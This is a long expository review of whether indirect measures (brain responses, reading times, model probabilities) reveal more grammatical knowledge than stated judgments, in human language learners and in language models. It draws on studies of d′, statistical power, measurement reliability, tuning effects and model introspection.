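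In *Number processing outside awareness*, Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) ran three new experiments with equal numbers of trials in the two tasks. They varied the contrast and duration of the hidden numbers in case an advantage existed only under certain conditions, but found none. When the numbers were easy to see, reaction times were less sensitive than stated answers. *Empirical Investigation of Direct and Indirect Measures of Consciousness* (2025), a dissertation from the University of Tübingen, where Zerweck and colleagues also worked, reports nine experiments with numbers and simple lines. Some used brain recordings or let participants rate their confidence, but none of the nine provided evidence of an advantage.

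These results are consistent, but they come largely from one research group and concern things people can barely see. A language learner has trouble with *el casa* because she doesn't know enough Spanish, not because she can't see it clearly. The true sensitivities may therefore differ between the two fields, even though the statistical mistake is the same.

### The Spanish and French results on one scale

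The original Spanish and French studies reported brain responses as voltages, so the following d′ values are new estimates, not published findings.

The Spanish students gave the right answer for 80.33% of the correct sentences and 51.92% of the faulty ones, averaged over all three constructions. The second figure looks like guessing, but the students rejected fewer than 20% of the correct sentences. Their d′ was therefore

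z(0.519) − z(0.197) = 0.05 − (−0.85) = 0.90

They were reluctant to call a sentence wrong, but they could partly tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. On gender alone, their d′ was at least about 0.4. This is a minimum because a preference for one answer can make the percentage correct understate sensitivity but not overstate it. For the P600 to distinguish the sentences better than their judgments did, the average P600 difference would have to be more than 0.4 times the noise in the recording of a single sentence. If that noise were 10 microvolts, the difference would have to be more than 4 microvolts.

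In the French experiment, the line fitted by McLaughlin and colleagues gives an N400 difference of about 2.1 microvolts for a student with 14 hours of teaching. Dividing this by the noise in a single recording gives d′. The noise levels in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much d′ depends on them.

| Assumed noise in one recording | d′ of the N400 | Words and pseudowords classified correctly |
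|---|---|---|
| 5 microvolts | 0.42 | 58% |
| 10 microvolts | 0.21 | 54% |
| 15 microvolts | 0.14 | 53% |
| 20 microvolts | 0.11 | 52% |

Meyen and colleagues' reanalysis provides a rough check, with d′ estimates of 0.09 to 0.16 for the electrical brain responses in those studies, similar to the lower rows of the table. One of these responses, an N400 to words that participants could not consciously identify, had a d′ of 0.09, compared with 0.14 for stated judgments about the words. Clearly visible French words may well produce a stronger response.

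The French students' judgments had a d′ of 0.0, so even a weak N400 could show greater sensitivity. But the 0.0 is an estimate. By Meyen and colleagues' formula, with 18 students judging 112 strings each, its margin of error is about ±0.13. The N400's d′ would be slightly above that range with 10 microvolts of noise, and close to the top or inside it with 15 or 20. The N400's d′ also has its own margin of error. The French result is still the best candidate for an indirect task advantage among the learner studies, but the advantage would be small.

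### What a noisy recording leaves out

A defender of the brain evidence can reply that the student's brain may separate words from pseudowords much better than these calculations suggest. A d′ of 0.2 describes how well the scalp recording separates them, and much of the noise in such a recording comes from muscles, eye movements and brain activity unrelated to the word. In the birth-weight example, by contrast, the variation is in the information the guesser uses.

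Reaction times from native speakers suggest how large the gap can be. In Jiang's word-monitoring experiment, native speakers of English responded 98 ms later when a regular verb lacked its past tense ending. Meyen and colleagues list estimates of the variation in individual reaction times, from about 80 to 300 ms. On those figures, the delay has a d′ between 0.3 and 1.2, and someone using it to detect errors would be right 56% to 73% of the time. Yet native speakers judged 96% of Ellis's sentences correctly without a time limit, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.5. They know the past tense better than their reaction times suggest.

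This reply leaves open the possibility of hidden knowledge but gives no evidence for it. A person may still have the knowledge when an indirect measure has a low d′. But to show that her brain registered more than she reported, researchers need an indirect measure with a higher d′ than her reports. Similarly, a recording can help someone find faults in a text only if it contains information about those faults.

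Averaging removes some of the noise. If each recording has 10 microvolts of noise, the average of 25 recordings has 2, and the French students' d′ rises from about 0.2 to 1. But pooling 25 judgments would also improve any sensitivity they had, so a fair comparison has to treat both measures the same way.

### When the two measures move in opposite directions

Another reply is to look for double dissociations, in which the same change in the experiment strengthens the indirect effect and makes the stated judgments worse. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) recommend this in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, and say that some convincing cases of priming without awareness do exist. Vorberg and colleagues found a double dissociation in 2003, when the effect of a hidden shape on reaction times grew across conditions in which people became less able to identify it. If both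 measures rose with the amount of conscious information, they could not move in opposite directions. This argument doesn't require a d′ of zero or a common scale for the two measures.

The Spanish results resemble a double dissociation. Gender errors produced a P600 and number errors did not, although the students were better at judging number. But the missing P600 to number errors is a null result from 20 people, so researchers would first have to show that the response to gender errors was significantly larger than the response to number errors. The two conditions also involve different errors. If number errors produce a smaller P600 for some unrelated reason, a single source of knowledge could explain both measures. A stronger test would keep the error the same and change something else, such as the time available or the amount of practice.

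Schmidt and Biafora also require the question to be about the same feature that causes the indirect effect. If a hidden shape affects reaction times through its color, experimenters should ask about its color rather than whether anything was there. The French experiment may fail this test, as it may fail Shanks and St. John's information criterion. Sentence judgments raise a similar problem. A P600 follows one word, but a learner may reject the sentence because of another word she wrongly thinks is a mistake. Asking her whether the article fits the noun would match the P600 more closely.

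Even reports about the same thing can disagree. Schmidt and Biafora describe an experiment in which Koster and colleagues asked 24 trained observers about a briefly flashed shape. As the interval before the next shape changed, some reports became more common and others rarer. The observers' accuracy in identifying the shape followed a different pattern from many of their descriptions. A single yes-or-no question can therefore miss things that a person would report if asked differently.

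### Awareness tests that are too small

A test with few participants or few questions can make people look unaware of things they know. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies of a task in which people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements of letters appear repeatedly, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. Afterwards, experimenters test whether participants recognize the repeated arrangements. If participants don't score significantly better than chance, the experimenters usually conclude that the learning was unconscious.

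Of 181 such tests, 78.5% found no significant awareness. But 21.5% did, when only about 5% would have by chance. Where Vadillo and colleagues could calculate an effect size, the average was 0.31 standard deviations above chance. The median test had 16 participants, which gives it only a 21% chance of detecting an effect that small. It would have needed 84 for an 80% chance. Pooling the tests that had individually found no significant awareness also revealed some. *Regressive research* reports an average effect of 0.16 across 67 of these experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.22.

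The number of questions also affects whether a test detects awareness. Experimenters typically measured search times over hundreds of trials but rarely asked more than 40 recognition questions. In one experiment, awareness was not significant after 24 questions but was after 96. Vadillo and colleagues also point out that people may learn only a few of the 12 repeated arrangements. Someone who recognizes two of them and guesses the rest will score close to chance overall, despite consciously remembering those two.

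Choosing only people who score at chance does not solve the problem. Vadillo and colleagues simulated 1,000 participants whose search times and recognition scores depended on the same memory, with separate random noise in each. The average participant found the T 100 ms faster in repeated arrangements. Those who scored at or below chance on recognition were still about 70 ms faster, because many of them had been unlucky on the recognition test. An experimenter who picked the learners with the worst grammar judgments and found a P600 could be making the same mistake. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* adds that awareness tests of this kind usually have low reliability, so many people classified as unaware probably have some conscious knowledge.

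The strongest counterevidence comes from larger samples. *Task-based memory systems in contextual-cueing of visual search and explicit recognition* reports that Colagiuri and Livesey tested very large groups and found no relationship between faster search and awareness. In Vadillo and colleagues' simulation, a single memory produced a correlation of about 0.3, which a very large study should detect even though a small one could miss it.

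The French, Spanish and Dutch results each come from only about 20 learners, which weakens both sides of the learner evidence. If the true P600 to Spanish number errors were as weak as the awareness effect in the search studies, an experiment with 20 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Some of the cases where learners seemed to judge grammar well without a brain response could therefore be false negatives too.

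### Differences between people that don't last

Researchers often ask whether the people with the best judgments also have the largest indirect effects. They can answer this only if people who show large effects in one session also show them in another. Haller, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Replicate Me if You Can*, had people read ordinary German texts in four sessions, two with eye tracking and two with self-paced reading. They measured how much each reader slowed down for words that were longer, rarer, unexpected, or harder to connect to the rest of the sentence.

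Readers who slowed down more than others for long words did so consistently across sessions. Differences between readers were only moderately stable for rare words and measures of sentence structure, and had low stability for unexpected words. Agreement between eye tracking and self-paced reading was low to moderate for most effects. It was poor for effects that reflected how readers connected words grammatically, so a reader who looked sensitive to grammar with one method could look insensitive with the other.

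This can happen even when an effect is real and easy to replicate in a group. If everyone slows down by nearly the same amount, the group average is clear, but noise determines who appears to slow down most. Haller and colleagues simulated 100 people in two sessions, once with large true differences between people and once with small ones, keeping the average effect the same. People's effects in the two sessions correlated at 0.94 when the differences were large but only 0.06 when they were small, although the latter correlation would have been 0.95 without noise. More trials per person would reduce the problem.

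Unreliable measures also hide relationships between one test and another. A standard formula gives the correlation that researchers should expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If a reading-time effect has a reliability of 0.3 and a judgment test has a reliability of 0.7, their correlation would be only 0.46 even if both depended on exactly the same knowledge. Unreliability could therefore explain why Suzuki and DeKeyser's three measures of implicit knowledge were only weakly related, and why the Dutch learners who knew the gender of more nouns did not have a larger P600. Neither result is good evidence for or against two kinds of knowledge unless the researchers know how reliable their measures are.

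### Effects that cancel out

An average effect can also be zero because people respond in opposite ways. Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, checked whether this explained the null results in eight studies of unconscious processing. They applied five statistical tests, which can detect effects in individuals regardless of direction, to 26 null effects from 470 participants. They found no reliable evidence of effects hidden in this way. Two of the tests did detect such hidden effects among 136 null results from other areas of psychology.

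Yaron and colleagues describe growing skepticism about complex unconscious processing. Many early demonstrations failed to replicate, and others disappeared when researchers checked more carefully for awareness. Researchers still disagree about how much people can process without awareness, but opposite responses that cancel out in the average don't seem to explain the recent failures to find unconscious effects.

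Language learners can show opposite brain responses to errors, as Tanner and colleagues' first-year students of German did, so a flat average is harder to interpret than in studies of hidden numbers. Tests like those of Yaron and colleagues could help show whether learners with no average response really failed to register the errors. Researchers would still have to compare the sensitivity of the brain measure and the learners' reports on the same sentences to find out whether the learners' brains registered more than they reported.

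## What gap has been found between language models' probabilities and their stated judgments?

In 2023, language models usually did better when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to two sentences than when they asked the models about the sentences. The gap is smaller in larger models, and in several large models released since 2024, the stated judgments are more accurate than the probability comparisons.

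This gap is easier to measure than the one in language learners. Researchers can score a model's probabilities and its stated judgments as a percentage correct on the same pairs of sentences, instead of comparing brain voltages with stated judgments. But they need access to the probabilities, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models. OpenAI withdrew this access for one model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models that anyone can download, which are not the most capable.

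### The first experiments

Hu and Levy tested six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on four tasks. For each task they measured the model's probabilities and tried three prompts: a short question, an instruction that began "You are a helpful writing assistant", and a question placed after the sentence, so that more words separated the sentence from the answer.

In the first task, the models predicted the last word of a sentence. In the second, they chose which of two words fitted better, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the". The other two tasks tested grammar with 345 minimal pairs from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. The models judged each sentence alone in one task and chose the better sentence of each pair in the other.

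The probability readouts nearly always did as well as the prompts or better. The few exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when it received the instruction, and the GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well with the longer question when choosing between two words.

Part of the gap came from the way Hu and Levy scored judgments of single sentences. When they measured probabilities, a model was correct if it gave the good sentence a higher probability than the bad one. When they prompted it, the model had to answer "Yes" to the good sentence and "No" to the bad one, so a tendency to say "Yes" lowered its score. When the prompt included both sentences, accuracy rose in every model that had scored above chance.

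Hu and Levy also compared how strongly each method favored one answer over the other. The correlation between the methods weakened as the task and the prompt moved further from predicting the next word.

### Larger models answer better

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explained the gap with an idea from child psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, before they can talk, so a test that required speech would underestimate what they understand. Task demands like this are separate from the difficulty of the skill being tested. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the sums into word problems means the test also requires reading.

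Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would hurt less capable models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all trained only to predict text. The gap between probability readouts and prompted answers was smaller in larger models, both for predicting words and for choosing the grammatical sentence.

The result for grammar was only just significant (p = 0.046). In two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, the gap barely changed with model size, because the prompted answers stayed close to chance. Hu and Frank also followed one OLMo model through training. Its probability readouts for word prediction leveled off early, while its prompted answers improved more steadily.

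Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, extended the comparison to 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested through their probabilities than through prompts, while larger models did better with prompts.

Most of this work used English. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested models on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages, all involving agreement, such as between a subject and its verb. The table shows the largest model tested from each of six families. Each is a tuned model, meaning its developers trained it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

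| Tuned model | Parameters | Probability readout correct | Stated judgment correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 79.2% | 57.3% | 22 |
| TinyAya | 3.35 billion | 74.6% | 54.8% | 20 |
| Qwen 3 | 30 billion | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35 billion | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6 |

The two smallest models had the largest gaps. The gap also shrank with size within the Gemma 3 family, falling from 23 points in the smallest model to 4 in the largest for the seven languages with the most text online. For languages with very little text online, the gap was small at every size, but only because accuracy measured from probabilities was not far above chance.

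Chen and Jumelet turned off the models' written reasoning, so their results describe only immediate judgments. A model that can reason about a sentence before answering may do better.

### What tuning does to the probabilities

Gemma 4's gap is negative because tuning lowered its score on probability readouts much more than it lowered the score for its stated judgments, which got slightly worse. Before tuning, the base version scored 85.6% on probability readouts and 84.4% on prompts.

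Chen and Jumelet compared the base and tuned models pair by pair. The base model's probabilities were right and the tuned model's wrong for 14.5% of the pairs, while the reverse was true for only 2.9%. In one English example, the base model gave a higher probability to "Many details remain to be worked out" than to the same sentence with "remains". The tuned model did the opposite, even though there was no other noun near the verb to cause confusion. The pairs the tuned model got wrong tended to be those where the base model had separated the two sentences by a smaller margin.

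In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) found a larger reversal in English. They rebuilt BLiMP's 67 types of contrast with common, rare and very rare words to test whether models still separated good sentences from bad ones when the words were unfamiliar. They then compared the models' probabilities with their answers to a yes-or-no question about each sentence.

| Model | Version | Probability readout correct | Yes-or-no question correct |
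|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| | Tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Base | 75.3% | 82.7% |
| | Tuned | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | Base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| | Tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% |

Even these large base models scored higher when asked the question than on the probability readout, so tuning can't explain the whole reversal. Tuning raised scores on the question in all three model families. White and Arase write that tuning consistently lowers accuracy on probability readouts, but in their own results Llama's accuracy rises slightly.

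Tuned Gemma 4 is the extreme case. It can separate good sentences from bad ones when asked, but the probabilities it assigns to the same sentences barely do so. For a choice between two sentences, d′ is √2 × z(proportion correct), so its d′ is roughly 0.3 for the probability readout and 1.7 for the question. This gap is the opposite of the one Hu and Levy found. It is closer to the pattern in Jiang's readers, who knew the plural rule explicitly but didn't slow down when a sentence broke it.

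White and Arase suggest that after tuning, the probability of a bare sentence may reflect what the model has learned about holding a conversation as well as whether the sentence is grammatical. When they added context by putting the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence, the readout for tuned Gemma 4 rose from 58.9% to 66.2%, which is still well below the base model's score.

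For the question, White and Arase counted a pair as correct if "Yes" was more probable after the good sentence than after the bad one, so a model could answer "Yes" to both and still get full marks. This removes the effect of a bias towards "Yes", much as d′ does for people, but it is more lenient than Hu and Levy's scoring of single sentences. Some of the apparent improvement since 2023 may come from the change in scoring.

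The answer key is also less certain than in an ordinary grammar test. When three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs, at least two chose the intended sentence in 82% of cases. In the constructions where models did worse with rarer words, the speakers said they couldn't decide roughly a third of the time when the words were very rare. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, though the 29-point gap in tuned Gemma 4 is too large to dismiss for this reason.

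Even in a base model, a string's probability is an imperfect measure of whether it is grammatical, because it also depends on how likely people are to express its message. For example, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

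### The format of the question

Stated judgments can also do better than probabilities because a model is unlikely to write the sentence being judged. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested this with stress, shown here in capitals. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Both sentences are fine on their own, so a model has to use the question to choose between them.

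Pasternak gave 17 tuned models 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. Every model's probability readouts scored better than chance. In small models, the readouts also scored higher than prompting. In some larger models, prompting scored higher when the prompt showed both sentences and asked which was preferable. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters reached 95.3% with one version of this question, well above its readout.

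Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely put a word in bold or capitals unless something in the conversation calls for it. Both sentences in a pair are therefore improbable as output, which makes the difference between their probabilities less reliable. When the sentences are part of a question, the model doesn't have to produce them, so their oddness matters less.

If this is right, even stranger marking should hurt the readouts more than the answers. Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for the readouts. The answers now significantly beat the readouts in twelve of 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from five. The readouts still beat chance in every model, so the models' knowledge of stress wasn't limited to familiar ways of marking it.

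The same models did much worse when they had to answer yes or no about one sentence at a time, and with the random symbols their answers were close to guesses. *Explain-then-Process* (2025), which uses prompts about grammar to improve models' judgments, shows both sentences together because its models answered "Yes" too often in preliminary tests with single sentences. A low score on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about how a model would answer if asked differently.

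### Does a model consult its own probabilities?

Song and colleagues found that most of their models were accurate on both readouts and prompts, but the two methods often went wrong on different sentences. Agreement between them was low after allowing for chance, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Song and colleagues asked whether a model draws on the probabilities it would assign to a sentence when it answers a question about that sentence. They called this introspection. A high correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities would not by itself show introspection, because any two good models tend to agree about which sentences are grammatical.

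They solved this by comparing each model with very similar ones, such as copies that developers had trained in the same way from different random starting points. If a model's answers are based on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a similar model's. The experiment found no better match. On the sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no correct answer for the models to agree on.

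This is a null result, and with correlations this weak, a small advantage would be hard to detect. Still, it suggests we should not treat a model's answer as a report of its probabilities. Song and colleagues conclude that the explicit knowledge behind the answers is separate from the implicit knowledge a model uses to produce text.

Pasternak accepts that this may be true but offers two possible explanations. A model's answers might rest on something like factual knowledge, like knowing a bread recipe, and tell us little about how it handles language. Or the answers might depend on how the model interprets text it receives, while the readouts depend on how it produces text. Then the two methods would be a little like tests of comprehension and speaking, and neither would be the true measure. His experiments don't decide between these explanations.

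Hu and Levy distinguish their question from that of Beguš and colleagues (2023), who investigated whether models could analyze sentences as a linguist does, for example by drawing a correct tree diagram. A model could judge sentences accurately without being able to do this, as most native speakers do.

### Looking inside the network

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) studied models with a method they compare to decoding a person's brain activity. They recorded a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last word of each sentence. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the sentence was good or bad.

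He et al. tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and a tuned version. On syntax, probes of the models' internal representations scored 97%, while prompted answers scored 56.1%. Judgments based on the models' probabilities scored in between. Tuning hardly changed the probes' scores, but it improved the prompted answers about grammar. He et al. conclude that both probabilities and prompted answers underestimate what a model represents.

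Unlike the other methods, the probe has the advantage of learning from labeled examples of good and bad sentences. To check that it wasn't relying on shortcuts, He and colleagues also trained it on random numbers instead of the internal states, and lowered its scores on tasks it could still learn. This correction makes the result more credible, but the prompted model still doesn't get the same training.

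*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) later reported that probes generally separated good sentences from bad ones less well than probability comparisons did. The probes had the harder task, because they had to classify each sentence by a fixed threshold rather than choose the better of two. For some types of sentence, though, probes did better in nearly all models. The advantage of probes over readouts that He and colleagues found is therefore not a general rule.

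### Predicting how long people read

People generally take longer to read a word that is less predictable from the words before it, so researchers can also test which measurement from a language model best predicts how long people spend on each word. They usually convert the model's probability for each word into surprisal, −log₂ P(word | earlier words), which is higher for less probable words.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested 26 models against two sets of human reading times, one from eye tracking and one from self-paced reading. They first predicted reading times from word length and frequency, then measured how much adding the models' surprisal improved the prediction.

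Surprisal improved the prediction in every case, but the most capable models did not improve it the most. In the self-paced reading data, the smallest OPT model improved the prediction twice as much as the largest. Kuribayashi and colleagues describe the large models as "superhuman" at predicting the next word, which makes them worse models of human readers.

Tuning did not make the models more like human readers either. It lowered some models' scores and raised others'. But in 32 of 34 comparisons, tuned models predicted reading times less well than would be expected of base models that were equally good at predicting words.

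Kuribayashi and colleagues also asked tuned models directly how hard each word would be to process. These answers predicted reading times less well than the models' probabilities did. Some prompts that asked the model to complete a sentence in a particular way made its probabilities better predictors, but those of small base models were still better.

An indirect measure of human reading therefore resembles a model's probabilities more than its stated answers. However, the texts were ordinary stories and newspaper articles, so the result concerns how predictable words are, not how people react to errors. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, before large models' stated judgments began to outperform their probabilities.

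### Learning a new language from a prompt

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini, artificial-language experiments that other researchers had designed for people. The models learned from examples in a prompt, with no change to their parameters. Ma and Xu then asked the models what patterns they had noticed.

In the first experiment, most plurals in the examples ended in *-ka*, but some nouns had other endings. The models then completed sentences with new nouns. In the condition where five of the nine nouns took *-ka*, gpt-4o used it for 42% of the new plurals, compared with 76% for o3-mini and 65% for the people in the original study. When Ma and Xu questioned the models, gpt-4o did not identify *-ka* as the regular ending in any of its 15 runs, while o3-mini did so in 10.

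In the second experiment, certain short words had to come before certain longer ones, so "alt deech erd hift" was correct but "alt hift erd deech" was not. The models were given 24 correct sentences and then judged 96 new ones. gpt-4o rejected all the faulty sentences and accepted about 60% of the correct ones. It could describe the language's two types of word, but not which short word went with which longer ones, and it couldn't correct sentences that paired them wrongly.

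Because gpt-4o also rejected about 40% of the correct sentences, it may have been rejecting combinations that looked unfamiliar, as people may have done with Reber's letter strings. Its resemblance to a learner who detects an error without knowing the rule may therefore be superficial.

o3-mini rejected almost every sentence, good or bad. Yet when Ma and Xu asked it to correct faulty ones, it succeeded in almost all cases by referring back to the examples. In many runs, it said that it had accepted only sentences that matched an example. Its judgments therefore gave a poor picture of what it could do with the same material, because it had applied a very strict standard.

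The third experiment used strings of symbols that followed hidden rules, and the models got feedback on whether each answer was right. Both models improved with practice and did better on the simpler grammar, as people did.

Ma and Xu did not measure the models' probabilities, so all their evidence comes from answers to prompts. They use "implicit" to mean that nobody gave the models the rules, so the word describes the teaching method, as it did with Brocanto2. A model's account of how it made its judgments is also an answer to a prompt, and Song and colleagues' results give us reason to doubt that it describes what the model did.

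## Does the human case make the gap in language models unsurprising?

The human case makes it unsurprising that a language model's probabilities and its stated judgments sometimes disagree. It doesn't show which of the two should be more accurate, and it gives little reason to think the disagreement has the same cause in models as in people.

### The argument from analogy

Someone who thinks the human evidence explains the gap in models might argue as follows:

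1. People sometimes respond differently to good and bad sentences while their stated judgments fail to separate them.
2. This happens because judging a sentence takes more than processing it. A person also has to understand the question, notice her own reaction and turn it into an answer.
3. A language model can process a sentence without a question about it, and answering such a question also takes more than processing the sentence.
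4. We should therefore expect a model's probabilities to separate some sentences that its stated judgments do not.
5. The gap in models therefore has the same cause as the gap in people.

Steps 4 and 5 are different claims. People and models could both have a gap for unrelated reasons, just as a person and a laptop can both slow down on a hot day. We could therefore be right to expect a gap in models but wrong about why it occurs.

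Step 1 is less secure than it looks. Most of the learner experiments did not put the two measures on one scale, and even the French words, the best candidate, would show only a small advantage for the brain response. But step 4 hardly needs step 1, because we can predict the gap in language models without knowing anything about brain responses. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer "Is this sentence grammatical?"

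The human evidence also includes many results that go against step 4. Jiang's readers showed on a written test that they knew the plural rule, but they did not slow down when a sentence broke it. Someone who knew all of this research in 2022 could have predicted that probability readouts and direct questions would give different results for a model, but not that small models would do better on the readouts and large models on the questions.

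### Which human causes have a counterpart in a model?

Task demands, a bias towards "yes" and lack of practice at judging all have clear counterparts in models. Measurement noise explains much less in models than in people, and there is little evidence that models have anything like separate memory systems.

Task demands can hide knowledge in both people and models, but the demands differ because people and models don't find the same things hard. Tokowicz and MacWhinney's students of Spanish presumably understood what the experimenters were asking. If the task hid some of their knowledge, it may have been because they lacked the confidence to act on a faint reaction. A small base model may fail earlier, by not treating the question as something to answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from outside grammar, the false-belief test, where the test-taker must predict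 what someone with wrong information will think. A base model that can't reply in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

Bias towards "yes" is easier to compare between people and models. The Spanish students were reluctant to call a sentence wrong, and many models also answer "Yes" too often. Hu and Levy limited the effect by averaging a model's accuracy on good sentences with its accuracy on bad ones, so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 50%.

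But bias can't explain all of the gap in models. In his study of stress, Pasternak added up the log probabilities of the right answers to both sentences in a pair and compared that total with the total for the wrong answers. A constant preference for "Yes" raises both totals equally, so it cancels out. The yes-or-no answers still did worse than a choice between the two sentences. Seeing both sentences also seems to help people. Pasternak cites research in which forced choices between sentences were more powerful than ratings of single sentences.

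Measurement noise could explain much of the apparent gap in learners, but not the gap in models, where researchers score both methods on the same scale. The analogy therefore uses the gap in people to explain a gap in models that is, in this respect, better established.

Lack of practice is a plausible cause of the gap in both language learners and language models. A learner may have spent hundreds of hours reading and speaking but few hours judging isolated sentences. A base model has only been trained to predict text, and most text doesn't contain judgments about whether a sentence is acceptable. Pasternak suggests testing grammar through tasks that are probably more common in training data, such as writing code. If small models did better on those tasks, their difficulty with judging sentences would be partly due to the unfamiliar task, not just to having to answer a question.

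In people, declarative and procedural memory depend on different parts of the brain. A language model uses the same network to compute the probability of a sentence and to answer a question about it, but that network could still contain separate mechanisms. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes models trained on arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. One model had developed a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier still interfered with its performance on new sums.

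Something similar could happen with grammar, but experiments on arithmetic don't show that it does. Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The answers could come from a separate mechanism, or the same mechanism could give different results because a sentence and a question about it are different inputs.

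### How the measures differ

Training teaches a model to produce next-word probabilities, so a readout measures the task that a base model has been trained on most. A P600 is a by-product, because a student learns Spanish to understand and speak it, not to change the voltage on her scalp. We therefore have more reason to expect useful information in a readout than in an ERP.

A readout is also exact, because a model computes the same probability each time it is given the same sentence. An ERP emerges only after researchers average many noisy recordings. Readouts can still mislead, because a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. Repeating the measurement doesn't reduce that error, though it does reduce the noise in an ERP.

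Hu and Frank suggest measuring how quickly a person reacts to a word she has just heard. This is closer to a readout because it can reveal what she expected without anyone asking her.

The nearest counterpart of an ERP may be a model's internal state, which researchers can record without using the model's probabilities or answers. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* used the internal states of 25 base models to classify sentences as good or bad. The researchers averaged the states for good sentences and for bad ones, then classified new sentences by the difference between the averages. They needed to know in advance which sentences were good, as do researchers who sort ERP recordings into those for correct and faulty sentences.

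The researchers also trained this method on unusually improbable good sentences and unusually probable bad ones, to check that it wasn't just detecting improbable sentences. If it had relied on probability, it should have failed on new sentences, but its average accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points at most. Using the internal states to choose the better sentence of each pair worked up to 13 points worse than comparing probabilities in small models, but up to 7 points better in larger ones. Sentence probabilities therefore don't capture everything a model represents about grammar.

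The largest difference between people and models is in the stated judgment. Electrodes record a learner's P600, while she gives her verdict by pressing a button, so the human gap is between two kinds of response. In a model, both measures come from the output layer, after different texts, so the gap is between two uses of the same kind of response. Calling the model's two measures "implicit" and "explicit" makes them sound more different than they are.

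Researchers can also get more information from a model's verdict than from a person's answer, because they can read the probabilities behind it. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after a good sentence and 0.8 after a faulty one. A user would probably see "Yes" both times, but White and Arase would count the pair as correct because "Yes" was more probable after the good sentence. A student who presses "yes" twice doesn't reveal such a difference unless the experimenter also asks how certain she is. Comparing probabilities can therefore detect a distinction that doesn't show in the model's visible answers, much as an indirect measure can in people.

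### Is the probability readout a model's competence?

Hu and Levy proposed that a model's probabilities show its competence and its responses to prompts show its performance. This proposal fit the models they tested in 2023, whose answers usually did worse than their probabilities.

Later models fit Hu and Levy's proposal badly. In White and Arase's experiment, tuned Gemma 4's answers were far more accurate than its probabilities. If the probabilities measured its competence, as the proposal holds, the model would be performing far better than its competence allows. A student can do that by cheating on a test, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, but a model can't easily copy answers about newly built sentences. It seems more likely that the probabilities don't capture all of the model's competence.

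Millière and Rathkopf define competence differently, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Under this definition, readouts and answers both count as performance, and good results on either can be evidence of competence. This fits the newer results better. But researchers still have to decide which conditions are ideal, and a prompt that gives a model a lot of help might teach it something new instead of revealing what it could already do.

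Extra time now helps many language models, which do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. This counters Roni Katzir's argument against distinguishing competence from performance in models. He argued that extra time helps a tired person but not a model, so a model's failures must be failures of competence. According to Millière and Rathkopf, theoretical work shows that standard models can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through the network. Each word a model writes gives it another pass, in which it can use what it has already written.

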